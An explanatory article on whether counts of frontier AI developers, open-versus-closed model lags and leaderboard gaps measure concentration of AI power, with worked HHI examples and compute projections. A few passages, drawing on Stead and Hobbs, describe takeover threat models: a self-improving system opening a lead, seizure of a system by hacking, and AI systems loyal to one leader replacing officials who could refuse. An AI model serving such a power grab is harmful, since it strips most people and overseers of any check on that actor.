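# Counting frontier AI developers and measuring the leader's lead as indicators of concentration

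## What the three measures are and what concentration means

Concentration is the degree to which a few actors hold most of something. Economists usually apply the word to sales in a market. In debates about artificial intelligence, it also covers the ability to build the most capable models, the computing hardware, the customers and their money, and the power to decide what AI systems do. Many people who forecast AI or argue over how to govern it worry that a handful of companies or governments will end up holding most of this, and want to know whether it is already happening.

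"AI power becomes concentrated" is hard to forecast because it has no definite date. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, the governance researchers Stead and Hobbs describe the extreme case as one where AI lets a single actor or small group gain enough power to severely disempower most people, and the resulting order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Every part of that description is a matter of degree. They also say that one laboratory or country might build up a lead gradually, a system that improves itself might open a gap quickly, or somebody might gain the power at once by hacking or seizing a system. In the gradual case, two people who agreed on every fact could still choose dates years apart.

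There is also no established measure to use instead. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes a composite measure of who holds power over AI because earlier work was mostly theoretical and paid little attention to measurement.

So people use published numbers instead. Three are common: how many models or developers exceed a given amount of training compute, how many months the followers trail the leader, and how far apart developers are on a leaderboard. These are useful for forecasting because questions about them can be resolved, but none of them measures concentration in the economist's sense.

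### Three numbers a forecaster can look up

A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A compute threshold is a fixed amount of training compute. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) to pick out models that pose "systemic risks". Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model to reach 10^26 FLOP in the data of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. One company can train several of these models. To count frontier developers, meaning organisations that train models at or near the highest capability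 or training compute of their time, someone has to group the models by owner and decide how close counts as "near".

The lag in months usually measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the weights) and run it, while outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, if at all. Comparing the two takes a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, or an index that combines several benchmarks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model on that index was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. The lag was 93 days, because the first closed model to reach that level, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier. It had been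 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. This backward-looking lag measures how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability, not how long Moonshot will need to match the best closed model on 3 December, which scored 368. The lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months in general capability (May 2026) and six to seven months in cyber capabilities (October 2026).

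A leaderboard ranks models by score. Arena is the one that comes up most in arguments about concentration. People vote between two anonymous answers to the same prompt, and a formula like the one used for chess ratings turns the votes into a rating for each model. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led in March 2026 with a rating of 1,503. The highest-rated Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was 39 points behind at 1,464.

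### How economists measure concentration

Economists measure concentration using firms' market shares. The simplest measure is the concentration ratio, the combined share of the largest few firms, often the top four. It is easy to explain but leaves out a lot of information, since it is the same whether the four firms are equal in size or one is much larger than the others.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, keeps that information. Square each firm's percentage share and add up the squares:

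HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopolist has a share of 100, so the maximum HHI is 10,000. Squaring gives large firms much more weight than small ones. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of firms, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI.

If five developers each use 20% of the compute that goes into frontier training, each contributes 400 points to the HHI. The HHI is 2,000 and the effective number is 5. If one of them instead uses 60% and the other four use 10% each, the leader contributes 3,600 points and the others contribute 400 in total. The HHI rises to 4,000 and the effective number falls to 2.5, although the count of developers is still five.

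The count can even move the wrong way. Let fifteen small newcomers enter with 1% each, while the leader grows to 65% and its four old rivals shrink to 5%:

| Shares of compute (invented figures) | Developers | Top-four share | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 20% | 5 | 80% | 2,000 | 5 |
| One at 60%, four at 10% | 5 | 90% | 4,000 | 2.5 |
| One at 65%, four at 5%, fifteen at 1% | 20 | 80% | 4,340 | 2.3 |

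The field in the last row has four times as many developers as the one above it and is more concentrated. (The top-four share, meanwhile, is the same as in the field of five equals, which is why economists don't rely on it alone.)

It helps to see exactly how much a count contributes. The HHI splits into two parts:

HHI = 10,000/N + the sum of squared differences between each share and the average share

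The first part depends only on the number of firms, N, and is the lowest value the index can take with that many firms. The second part measures inequality among their shares, which a count of firms doesn't capture. In the 60-10-10-10-10 case each part is 2,000, so half of the concentration comes from having only five developers and half from one being much larger than the others.

Real counts have this limitation. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, an OECD policy brief, reports that the number of developers of language models for cognitive tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. That increase lowers the minimum possible HHI from about 1,111 to about 213. The actual HHI is unknown because calculating it requires market shares. According to the brief, data on market shares are difficult to obtain, but the market is still highly oligopolistic.

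A threshold that moves with the frontier works slightly better. Epoch AI also counts models trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run, and treats a higher count as a sign that compute is less concentrated near the frontier. This is somewhat reasonable, since no model above such a threshold can be negligible next to the largest. But the count gives little information about concentration because it ignores differences in size among the runs above the threshold. Five such runs have an effective number of 5 if they are all the same size, but about 1.9 if four of them only just exceed the threshold.

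US antitrust agencies use the HHI to screen mergers. Under their 2010 guidelines, a market counted as highly concentrated above 2,500 points. A 2023 revision lowered the threshold to 1,800, which even the five equal developers would exceed. The agencies set these thresholds for mergers between firms that sell competing products, so they don't indicate when a concentration of something like compute becomes politically dangerous.

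### A distance contains no shares

A count sets a minimum value for the HHI. A lag or a rating gap can't, because both measure distance and neither includes shares. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and would have been so whether Moonshot served half the world's users or one in a thousand.

The lag also doesn't depend on the number of actors, because Raschka compares each open-weight model with the first closed model from any company to match it. If six closed developers had been level at the top and five of them had then gone bankrupt, leaving only Anthropic, the lag would still have been 93 days, although most people would say that the industry had become much more concentrated.

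A lead expressed as a percentage is easy to mistake for a share. Stanford HAI reports the 39-point gap on Arena as a lead of 2.7%, which is the difference between the two ratings divided by one of them. It isn't a share, so it can't go into a concentration index.

Distances are still useful, but anyone who cites a short lag as evidence against concentration is relying on further premises and ought to state them. These are roughly that users would accept the follower's model as a substitute, that the follower (or whoever hosts its weights) has enough chips to serve them, that switching is easy, and that the leader can't do anything decisive in the months when it is alone. The premise about chips looks the weakest, but if all four hold, a small distance does limit what the leader can get away with.

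The OECD brief finds that the number of developers offering the best available quality at a given price rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and that a developer keeps its place in this group for only a few months. It takes this as evidence of competitive pressure on the leaders. Economists call such a market contestable, meaning that firms' positions stay open to challenge, even if a few firms hold nearly all of the market. The brief also warns that the supply of chips and cloud services is heavily concentrated, and that preferential deals with suppliers could give a handful of companies a definitive advantage. So the models may look closely matched while control of what is needed to train and run them becomes more concentrated.

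Inferring high concentration from a long lag also requires assuming that the leader turns its lead into a lasting advantage, such as locked-in customers or faster research. Stead and Hobbs include this assumption in their gradual route, in which a lead grows in increments and then reinforces itself. A lead that stays at four months year after year and brings no lasting advantage is a weaker reason for alarm.

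### Concentration of what?

How well an HHI measures concentration depends on which quantity is divided into shares. For AI there are at least four candidates, and concentration in one may not change in step with concentration in the others.

Lags and leaderboards measure capability, which doesn't divide into shares. When one developer's model gets better at mathematics, no other model gets worse at it, and the scores don't add up to a fixed total, so we can't compute an HHI of capability. This is a good part of why people use distances instead. A distance, or a count of developers within some distance of the top, is about the best available measure of capability.

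An HHI makes sense for compute because a chip that is busy with one company's training run is unavailable to everyone else, so the shares add up to 100%. But the result depends on whether chips are assigned to their owners or their users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) treats how much compute exists, who owns it and who uses it as separate matters. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from cloud providers, so their shares by ownership would be very small. Yet OpenAI alone used an estimated 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. An HHI of owners would therefore give a very different picture of the industry from an HHI of users. A count of models above 10^26 FLOP corresponds to neither, since it concerns the size of single training runs.

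Revenue and use are closest to what antitrust economists normally measure. For most products, a company's share of revenue is roughly similar to its share of use. The two can differ widely for open-weight models, because a developer that publishes its weights may earn nothing from people who run the model on their own machines. Such a developer could have a large share of use and a tiny share of revenue, so anyone measuring concentration has to say which of the two matters for their argument.

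Concentration can also refer to control over decisions about who gets access, what the systems may do, and who can switch them off. This is the closest to what people fear and the hardest to measure. Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including against resistance, which doesn't require a large market share. A government that could compel five rival developers to obey it would hold concentrated control over an industry with an effective number of 5. Conversely, two or three companies might train all the best models while millions of users decide what to do with them.

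Control can also become more concentrated inside a single organisation. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state and company leaders have always depended on other people to carry out their wishes, such as generals, senior officials, boards and executives, any of whom could refuse or challenge them. AI systems loyal to the person at the top could take over much of that work. If that happened at a leading developer, control over a very powerful technology would pass from a few hundred people to one or two, but the developer count, the lag and the Arena ratings could all stay the same.

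## Three readings of the same figures

People can accept the same counts, lags and ratings and still disagree about whether AI power is becoming concentrated. Three positions come up most often. Some people think that capability is spreading to so many organisations that nobody can keep it to themselves. Others think that the leaders have a real advantage that public test scores understate. Still others think that test scores are the wrong thing to look at, since power comes from compute, money and control.

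The reception of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, shows how much these positions differ. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Before Moonshot published the weights, two government institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model on cyber tasks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts it significantly below the newest frontier models. Someone who cares mainly about compute could accept both results and think that neither matters much, because a strong release doesn't give Moonshot more chips.

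### Capability is spreading

This argument has three premises: more organisations reach any given level of capability over time, followers reach each new level within months of the leader, and first place changes too often for any developer to gain much from holding it. If all three are true, no developer can remain the only one with a capability for long, or keep whatever power comes from that.

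Korinek and Vipra (2024), two economists who worry about concentration, provide some of the best evidence for the first premise. They note in *Concentrating Intelligence* that OpenAI's GPT-4 had a significant lead over every other model in September 2023. Fourteen months later, 16 laboratories had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on the leaderboard now called Arena. xAI had entered the top three within 17 months of its founding, which they take as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can challenge the leaders. The OECD's rising count of developers also supports the premise.

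The usual source for the other two premises is Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, which concludes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". The two countries' models have traded places at the top of the rankings several times since early 2025, when R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, briefly matched the best American model. The chapter also reports that four companies are within 25 Arena points of one another, so they increasingly have to compete on cost and reliability. All four are American, though, so this is evidence of a close contest at the top but not of China catching up. Some of the chapter's other findings count against the argument. The best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026, and a high place on Arena may partly reflect how well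 a developer has adapted its model to the platform.

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial data company Bloomberg, reports a steeper trend. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that its analysts put Chinese models 9% behind American ones on benchmarks in May 2026 and 6% behind in June, after an average gap of 10% to 15% over the previous year. Mint reported that the gap had fallen to 3% by October, after DeepSeek had launched V4.1 Flash. Robert Lea, the analyst responsible, thinks Chinese researchers are learning to get more out of the hardware they can buy at home. If he is right, American restrictions on chip exports will do less to slow them down.

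Lea gives the most striking figures for a closing gap, but he qualifies them. He notes that only three of the 15 models in the ranking he uses are Chinese, that rankings can change fast, and that a shrinking gap doesn't mean Chinese companies will take the lead. He also thinks China has too many developers for the industry to make money. The industry has more than 1,100 language models and a price war, and he thinks it needs consolidation and might stay unprofitable until 2030.

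The argument in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) doesn't depend on the size of the gap. Gul describes the American frontier as a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In China, dozens of companies can build competitive models, and many of them have another main business. Meituan, a food delivery company, released its LongCat 2.0 model in June 2026, and by the end of that month LongCat was in the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The electronics company Xiaomi released its first models in 2025 and had nearly a fifth of OpenRouter's traffic within a year.

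Gul concludes that China has "no single point of failure", because one or two companies could stumble badly without taking the country off the frontier. He also suggests it may be a mistake to wait for one Chinese company to beat OpenAI at everything, since several companies could each beat it at something, as he thinks ByteDance has in video. Even CAISI, which generally finds Chinese models well behind, took the release of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 as a sign of "growing depth" in China's AI sector.

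This kind of depth is good evidence against concentration among companies. It is weaker evidence against concentration among countries, because one government has authority over all of those Chinese companies. The depth also doesn't extend to the very top, where Gul himself counts three firms.

### The lead is larger than public scores suggest

On this view, the leaders have a longer lead than the headlines suggest, and perhaps a growing one, because public benchmarks understate it. Anyone can train a model on a public benchmark's questions, or on very similar tasks, and a developer that wants to look close to the frontier has a strong reason to do so. Its scores then rise faster than its model's general ability. Private tests are harder to prepare for, so they measure the gap better, and followers are further behind on them.

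CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 was about as capable as American models from two months earlier, but CAISI found it similar to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. Much of the difference came from a few tests. On three mathematics benchmarks, V4 was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5, one of the best American models at the time. But on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI says that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and so didn't choose them to make V4 look bad.

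*How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks by the people who run one of them, reports a similar result. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The analysis explicitly speculates that the gap is larger still on real work, because developers also prepare for private benchmarks, though less directly, and because the big closed laboratories probably have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

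The same analysis also lists ways it might have overestimated the gap. People who run private tests often pay an outside company to host the open-weight models, and a faulty setup can make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI has also had some access to FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could have inflated the scores of closed models.

Nathan Lambert (2026) is a prominent advocate of open models, but his *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* gives a reason to expect the lead to last. He thinks followers can keep up wherever they can obtain a training environment that resembles the benchmark. Leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new environments, and followers buy them later at a steep discount. He expects open models to struggle in newer areas of work, such as law, accounting and healthcare, where the data are more private. But he calls it naive to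 attribute Chinese results to over-preparation alone. In his newsletter Interconnects, he describes the gap as holding steady at about six months, so he agrees that the lead is real but not that it is growing.

Others think the gap is growing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) quotes Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu, one of the Chinese developers trying to catch up, as saying that it may be widening. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap could reach nine months. The US had made it harder for Chinese firms to rent chips in other Asian countries, and American laboratories had made it harder to train on their models' outputs.

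CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, has some reason to be pleased when Chinese models do badly. It evaluates them because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to, and it describes itself as a key element in efforts "to secure and advance American leadership in AI". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda", and that an independent index from Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap, while CAISI finds a widening one.

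This seems a fair criticism of CAISI's trend. It does less to weaken the finding that private tests give a larger gap, because *How far behind are open models* reports the same result and its writers have no such mandate. The two aren't fully independent, though, since both use the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2. CAISI's trend is much less certain than that finding. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites an earlier UK AISI estimate that the gap for open models had shrunk from between six and ten months at the start of 2025 to between four and seven months.

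### Power follows compute, money and control

Power may be becoming concentrated even if the scores are close. A developer's power depends on how much work it can have its models do, how much it earns to pay for the next one, and who decides what the models are for. Companies differ far more in these respects than in their best test scores. If being large also makes it easier to grow, these differences will last, and a few companies could hold most of the power even though a dozen have similar scores.

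Korinek and Vipra explain why being large might have this effect. Training a model is a large fixed cost, while answering one more question is cheap. If training costs F, serving a customer costs c, and there are q customers, then

average cost per customer = F/q + c

Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the compute to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. To recover that cost, a hypothetical developer with a million customers would need $130 from each, while one with a hundred million would need only $1.30. The larger developer can charge less or spend the difference on a better model. They also cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems has roughly tripled every year, which raises the fixed cost F and increases the advantage of size. Because the same model is useful in many industries, a company that has already paid for one can enter another market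 cheaply.

Their description of the industry in November 2024 already combined close scores with concentrated resources. The top four developers were so close on the leaderboard that a user would have preferred the best model to the fourth-best only about 58% of the time. Yet OpenAI had a significant lead in users and revenue, and by one estimate from that year, the chip designer Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the chips that train and run these models. Large technology companies had also bought stakes in many of the laboratories, and OpenAI had insisted that investors in its latest funding round, including Nvidia, not invest in its rivals.

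OpenAI and Microsoft together reportedly took 69% of spending on generative AI. That figure is from the end of 2023, before most of the sixteen laboratories had caught up with GPT-4, so it can't show whether spending stayed concentrated after the scores converged.

Korinek and Vipra acknowledge that the last step of their argument, from markets to power, is speculative. They argue that if AI systems could do any cognitive task that people can do, the market for those systems would be the entire economy, and whoever controlled them would probably accumulate unprecedented power, well beyond the economy.

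Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined. It considers three ways in which a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute might make up for the gap. The developer could invent more efficient methods, but richer laboratories can run more experiments and pay researchers more. It could copy the leader's methods, but the leader can also copy from it, and will have moved on by the time the follower has trained a new model. Or it could train on the outputs of the leader's models, which is known as distillation. This helps followers more than leaders, and Epoch AI guesses that it reduces the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

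Epoch AI therefore concludes that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, though it acknowledges that the evidence is pretty limited. This conclusion is about who can build the best models, but it also bears on power if compute determines how much anyone can do with those models, which seems likely, since running them takes chips too. Epoch AI adds that companies with more compute can run more AI systems to speed up their own research, so their models could pull further ahead even if the ratio of their compute to their competitors' stayed the same.

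By December 2026 the mismatch between scores and resources was very large. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts Chinese models about six months behind, while the US has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. But the same figures can count against this view. If a country can stay within six months of the leader with a sixteenth of the compute, compute may not be so decisive.

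There are no comparable figures for control. Stead and Hobbs fear that a head of government could use AI to replace disobedient officials, and this would not require models better than anyone else's.

### Where the readings part

These views are more compatible than they sound. A lag of eight months, which CAISI presents as DeepSeek falling well short, is still only a matter of months, and a few companies could own most of the chips whether the lag is four months or ten. The disagreements that remain come down to six questions:

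- What does a count of developers count? Dozens have passed the level that GPT-4 reached in 2023, but far fewer are at the top today.
- Which lag does someone mean? It can run from open-weight to closed models or from Chinese to American ones, and it can rest on public or private tests. It can also look backward, as Raschka's does, or forward to when the follower will catch up.
- What is a gap in scores worth? A difference of 3% might be too small for users to notice, or it might decide whether a model can finish a long and difficult task.
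- Is catching up independent of the leader? ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely in the Americans' tracks.
- What is hidden? Outsiders can only test the models they have access to, and a leading laboratory could keep its best ones for itself or for a few chosen customers.
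- How much does a short lead matter? Half a year may be too little to secure a lasting advantage in an ordinary market, but it could be enough if the leader's models greatly speed up its own research.

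## Counting developers above a compute threshold

Regulators and forecasters sort developers by training compute mostly because it is practical. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives three reasons: fairly authoritative methods for measuring compute exist, a developer can estimate the figure before building the model, and outsiders such as data-centre operators may be able to check it. A model's capability, by contrast, only becomes clear once somebody has trained and tested it. But leading developers now publish less about how they train their models, so anyone counting models above a threshold usually has to estimate their compute, and the count depends a good deal on the estimation method.

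### How to estimate training compute

One method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs, and works through the example of ImageGPT, an image model from OpenAI. OpenAI had reported that training took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which can do at most 125 trillion operations a second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, and Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 30%:

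2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

The other method starts from the model and its training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The formula multiplies by 6 because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for any given token, so the formula counts only those. Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the numbers the formula needs, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation.

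That guess can change the estimate a lot. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a pair of language models, calculates their compute with the EU's versions of these formulas. The larger model took about 88,000 hours of chip time and 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The developers had measured utilisation while training the smaller model. If they had assumed 30% throughout, their estimate would have been less than half as large. Even 100% utilisation would have left the model far below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but for a model near the threshold, the guess could determine whether it counts.

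### Finding the models above 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI has published a list, running to about mid-2025, of 33 models that it thinks were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It reviewed recent releases from companies with enough hardware for such a training run, the top models on various benchmarks and leaderboards, and the most downloaded language models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It also looked for models from lesser-known laboratories that scored at least as well as the weakest of three models it had already placed above the threshold.

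So the search relies on capability, and so do many of the compute estimates. When a developer has disclosed too little for either formula, Epoch AI uses models with known compute to fit a curve relating compute to score on each benchmark. It then estimates the model's compute from its score on each benchmark and takes the median.

Epoch AI tested this on models whose compute it knew, leaving out each one and predicting its compute from the rest. The predictions were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly placed the model above the threshold. It overestimated DeepSeek-V2 by a factor of 4.6.

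These are the errors one would expect when a developer gets unusually good results from little compute. The method assumes that a good score took a normal amount of compute, so it mistakes an efficient follower for a rich one. This is bad for anyone who wants to use the count to study concentration, because whether followers have the resources or have found a way around needing them is a large part of what people disagree about. It also means that a rising count and a narrowing gap on benchmarks aren't independent pieces of evidence. (Epoch AI recommends leaving these estimates out of any analysis of how benchmark scores relate to compute, for the same reason.)

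Epoch AI didn't use this method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they may perform better with the same training compute. It included OpenAI's o1 and o3 partly because OpenAI had enough hardware to train them above the threshold. This is a sensible guess, but it counts a company's resources as evidence that its models belong on the list.

Epoch AI rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. None of the nine is for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which together account for 19 of the 33 models, so the count is least certain for these three companies. Epoch AI also lists 22 more models that it thinks fell below the threshold but can't confidently rule out.

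### Two projections

Epoch AI used six inputs for its projection of May 2025. The first three give the compute of the largest training run each year:

- the money spent on hardware for that run, which rises from about $3 billion at the start of 2025 to $200 billion in 2030
- the computing speed that a dollar buys, which improves by about 1.3 times a year
- the length of the run, which starts at 100 days and grows by about 13% a year

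Together these make the largest run grow by about 4.6 times a year. The other three inputs determine how many models there are and how their compute compares with the largest run:

- the total number of notable models each year, which grows by 18% annually to 162 in 2030 (a model is notable if, for example, it is highly cited, widely used or the best at something)
- the historical distribution of compute, which records what fraction of the largest run each model used between 2010 and 2024
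- the number of models that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, which grows by 11% a year to 11 in 2030

Epoch AI adjusts the historical distribution to fit the number of models near the top, randomly draws the projected number of models from it, and counts those above the threshold. The median scenario, which gave the earlier figure of 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, gives 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 in a conservative scenario, where spending on the largest run levels off at $30 billion, and 528 in an aggressive one, where it reaches $1 trillion.

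Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start from the world's total AI compute. They assume it grows by about 4.1 times a year and that developers use 40% of it to train models they release, falling to 30% from 2027. They divide this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of all training compute.

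| Models above 10^26 FLOP | Epoch AI, median | Kumar and Manning, median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 10 | 7 (3 to 11) |
| End of 2026 | 30 | 24 (12 to 38) |
| End of 2027 | 80 | 47 (27 to 81) |
| End of 2028 | – | 81 (45 to 148) |
| End of 2029 | 235 | – |

Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with an interval of 103 to 306.

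The projections are close for 2025 and 2026, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because both come from the same Epoch AI database. Kumar and Manning also make an assumption about concentration when they estimate what share of a year's training compute the largest run will take. If it takes half, at most two developers can do a run of that size, while if it takes 5%, up to twenty can. They gave more weight to small shares because they expected more newcomers at the top, so their forecast can't be evidence that frontier training will spread to more developers.

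### How the forecasts have fared

Both teams tested their methods on past data. Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals contained every count they compared for 2020 to 2023, but this wasn't a very demanding test because they had fitted their model to data from the same years. Epoch AI ran a harder test, using only data up to 2022 to predict how many new models would exceed each of four thresholds in 2024. Its predictions were off by five models on average, and by 8.5 when it used data only up to 2019.

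The forecast for 10^25 FLOP looks reasonable so far. Kumar and Manning expected 45 models by the end of 2025, with an interval of 32 to 64, and Epoch AI had already found 33 by about the middle of the year.

The 10^26 forecasts are much harder to score. Only two models on that list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI calls the second estimate speculative. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then one of the largest models in the world, is listed at 6.4 × 10^25. But in a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. With 16-bit arithmetic and the usual utilisation of 30% to 50%, that is roughly 1 to 7 × 10^26 FLOP. So two or three models were above 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, depending on how GPT-4.5's compute is estimated.

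Even less information is available for 2026. In September 2026, the largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI had released that model in July 2025. If the largest run had kept growing 4.6-fold a year since Grok-3, it would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. Growth may have slowed, or developers may have trained much larger models without disclosing enough for anyone to tell.

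No reliable compute estimate seems to be public for the leading closed models of 2026, although press reports allow a rough guess for one of them. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, on 100,000 chips over 90 to 120 days, but it doesn't name the chip. The total would be about 2 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP on H100s, or roughly 6 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 on the newer GB200s, which are about two and a half times as fast. If the report is right, Astra is almost certainly above 10^26 FLOP, but its run could have been anywhere from half to more than twice the size of Grok 4's.

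Developers may have trained many models above the threshold without disclosing enough for anyone to count them. The small number of known models therefore does not show that the projections of 24 to 30 models for the end of 2026 have failed.

### Why a fixed threshold fills up

Suppose that five developers each train one model a year. The largest uses 60% of the compute and the other four use 10% each, as in the earlier example with an HHI of 4,000. Everyone's compute then grows fivefold each year, so the shares never change:

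| Year (invented figures) | Largest run | Each of the other four | Total models above 10^26 | That year's models within a tenth of the largest | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 1 | 5 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 6 | 5 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 7.5 × 10^27 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 11 | 5 | 4,000 |

The same five developers have the same shares as before, and the total above 10^26 FLOP has risen only because the threshold has become easier to reach, so the increase doesn't show that the field has opened up. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2010 and May 2024, so any fixed threshold will go from exceptional to ordinary within a few years. In 2020, only two models had used more than 10^23 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's data on large models, but developers released more than 40 in 2023 alone.

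The fixed and relative counts moved in opposite directions from 2021 to 2023. In Kumar and Manning's data, the total number of notable models above 10^23 FLOP rose from 9 to 54, while the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest fell from 19 to 11.

Similarly, in Epoch AI's conservative scenario, only one or two developers keep investing at the highest level and compute becomes more concentrated near the largest run, yet the number of models above 10^26 FLOP still climbs to 61. When Epoch AI tested how much each input affects its results, the number of models near the largest run mattered a great deal at first but hardly at all by 2030, when 10^26 FLOP would be far below the frontier. So the longer a fixed threshold stays in place, the less a count above it reflects concentration at the top.

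A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest run, avoids this problem. Kumar and Manning's median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run from 2025 to 2028. A fall to three would indicate a real change, whereas the number of models above 10^26 FLOP could rise from 24 to 47 with no change in concentration.

Estimates of the relative count also differ between sources. Epoch AI gives a historical median of 3 models a year above a tenth of the largest run, while Kumar and Manning counted 7, 19, 16 and 11 for the years 2020 to 2023. The gap is probably due partly to the period covered, since Epoch AI's trend data go back to 2010 and it notes a rapid increase from 2019 to 2024. A difference between one source's figure and the other's is not evidence of a trend.

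One very large run can also change the relative count sharply. Before February 2025, the largest run on Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and every model on the list exceeds a tenth of that. Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, raised the threshold to 4.6 × 10^25. Only six models with a numerical estimate are above that, including Grok-3 and one that Meta was still training. The drop partly reflects a real change, because xAI had moved ahead in compute. But if GPT-4.5 used several times 10^26 FLOP, as its hardware suggests it might have, xAI was not nearly so far ahead.

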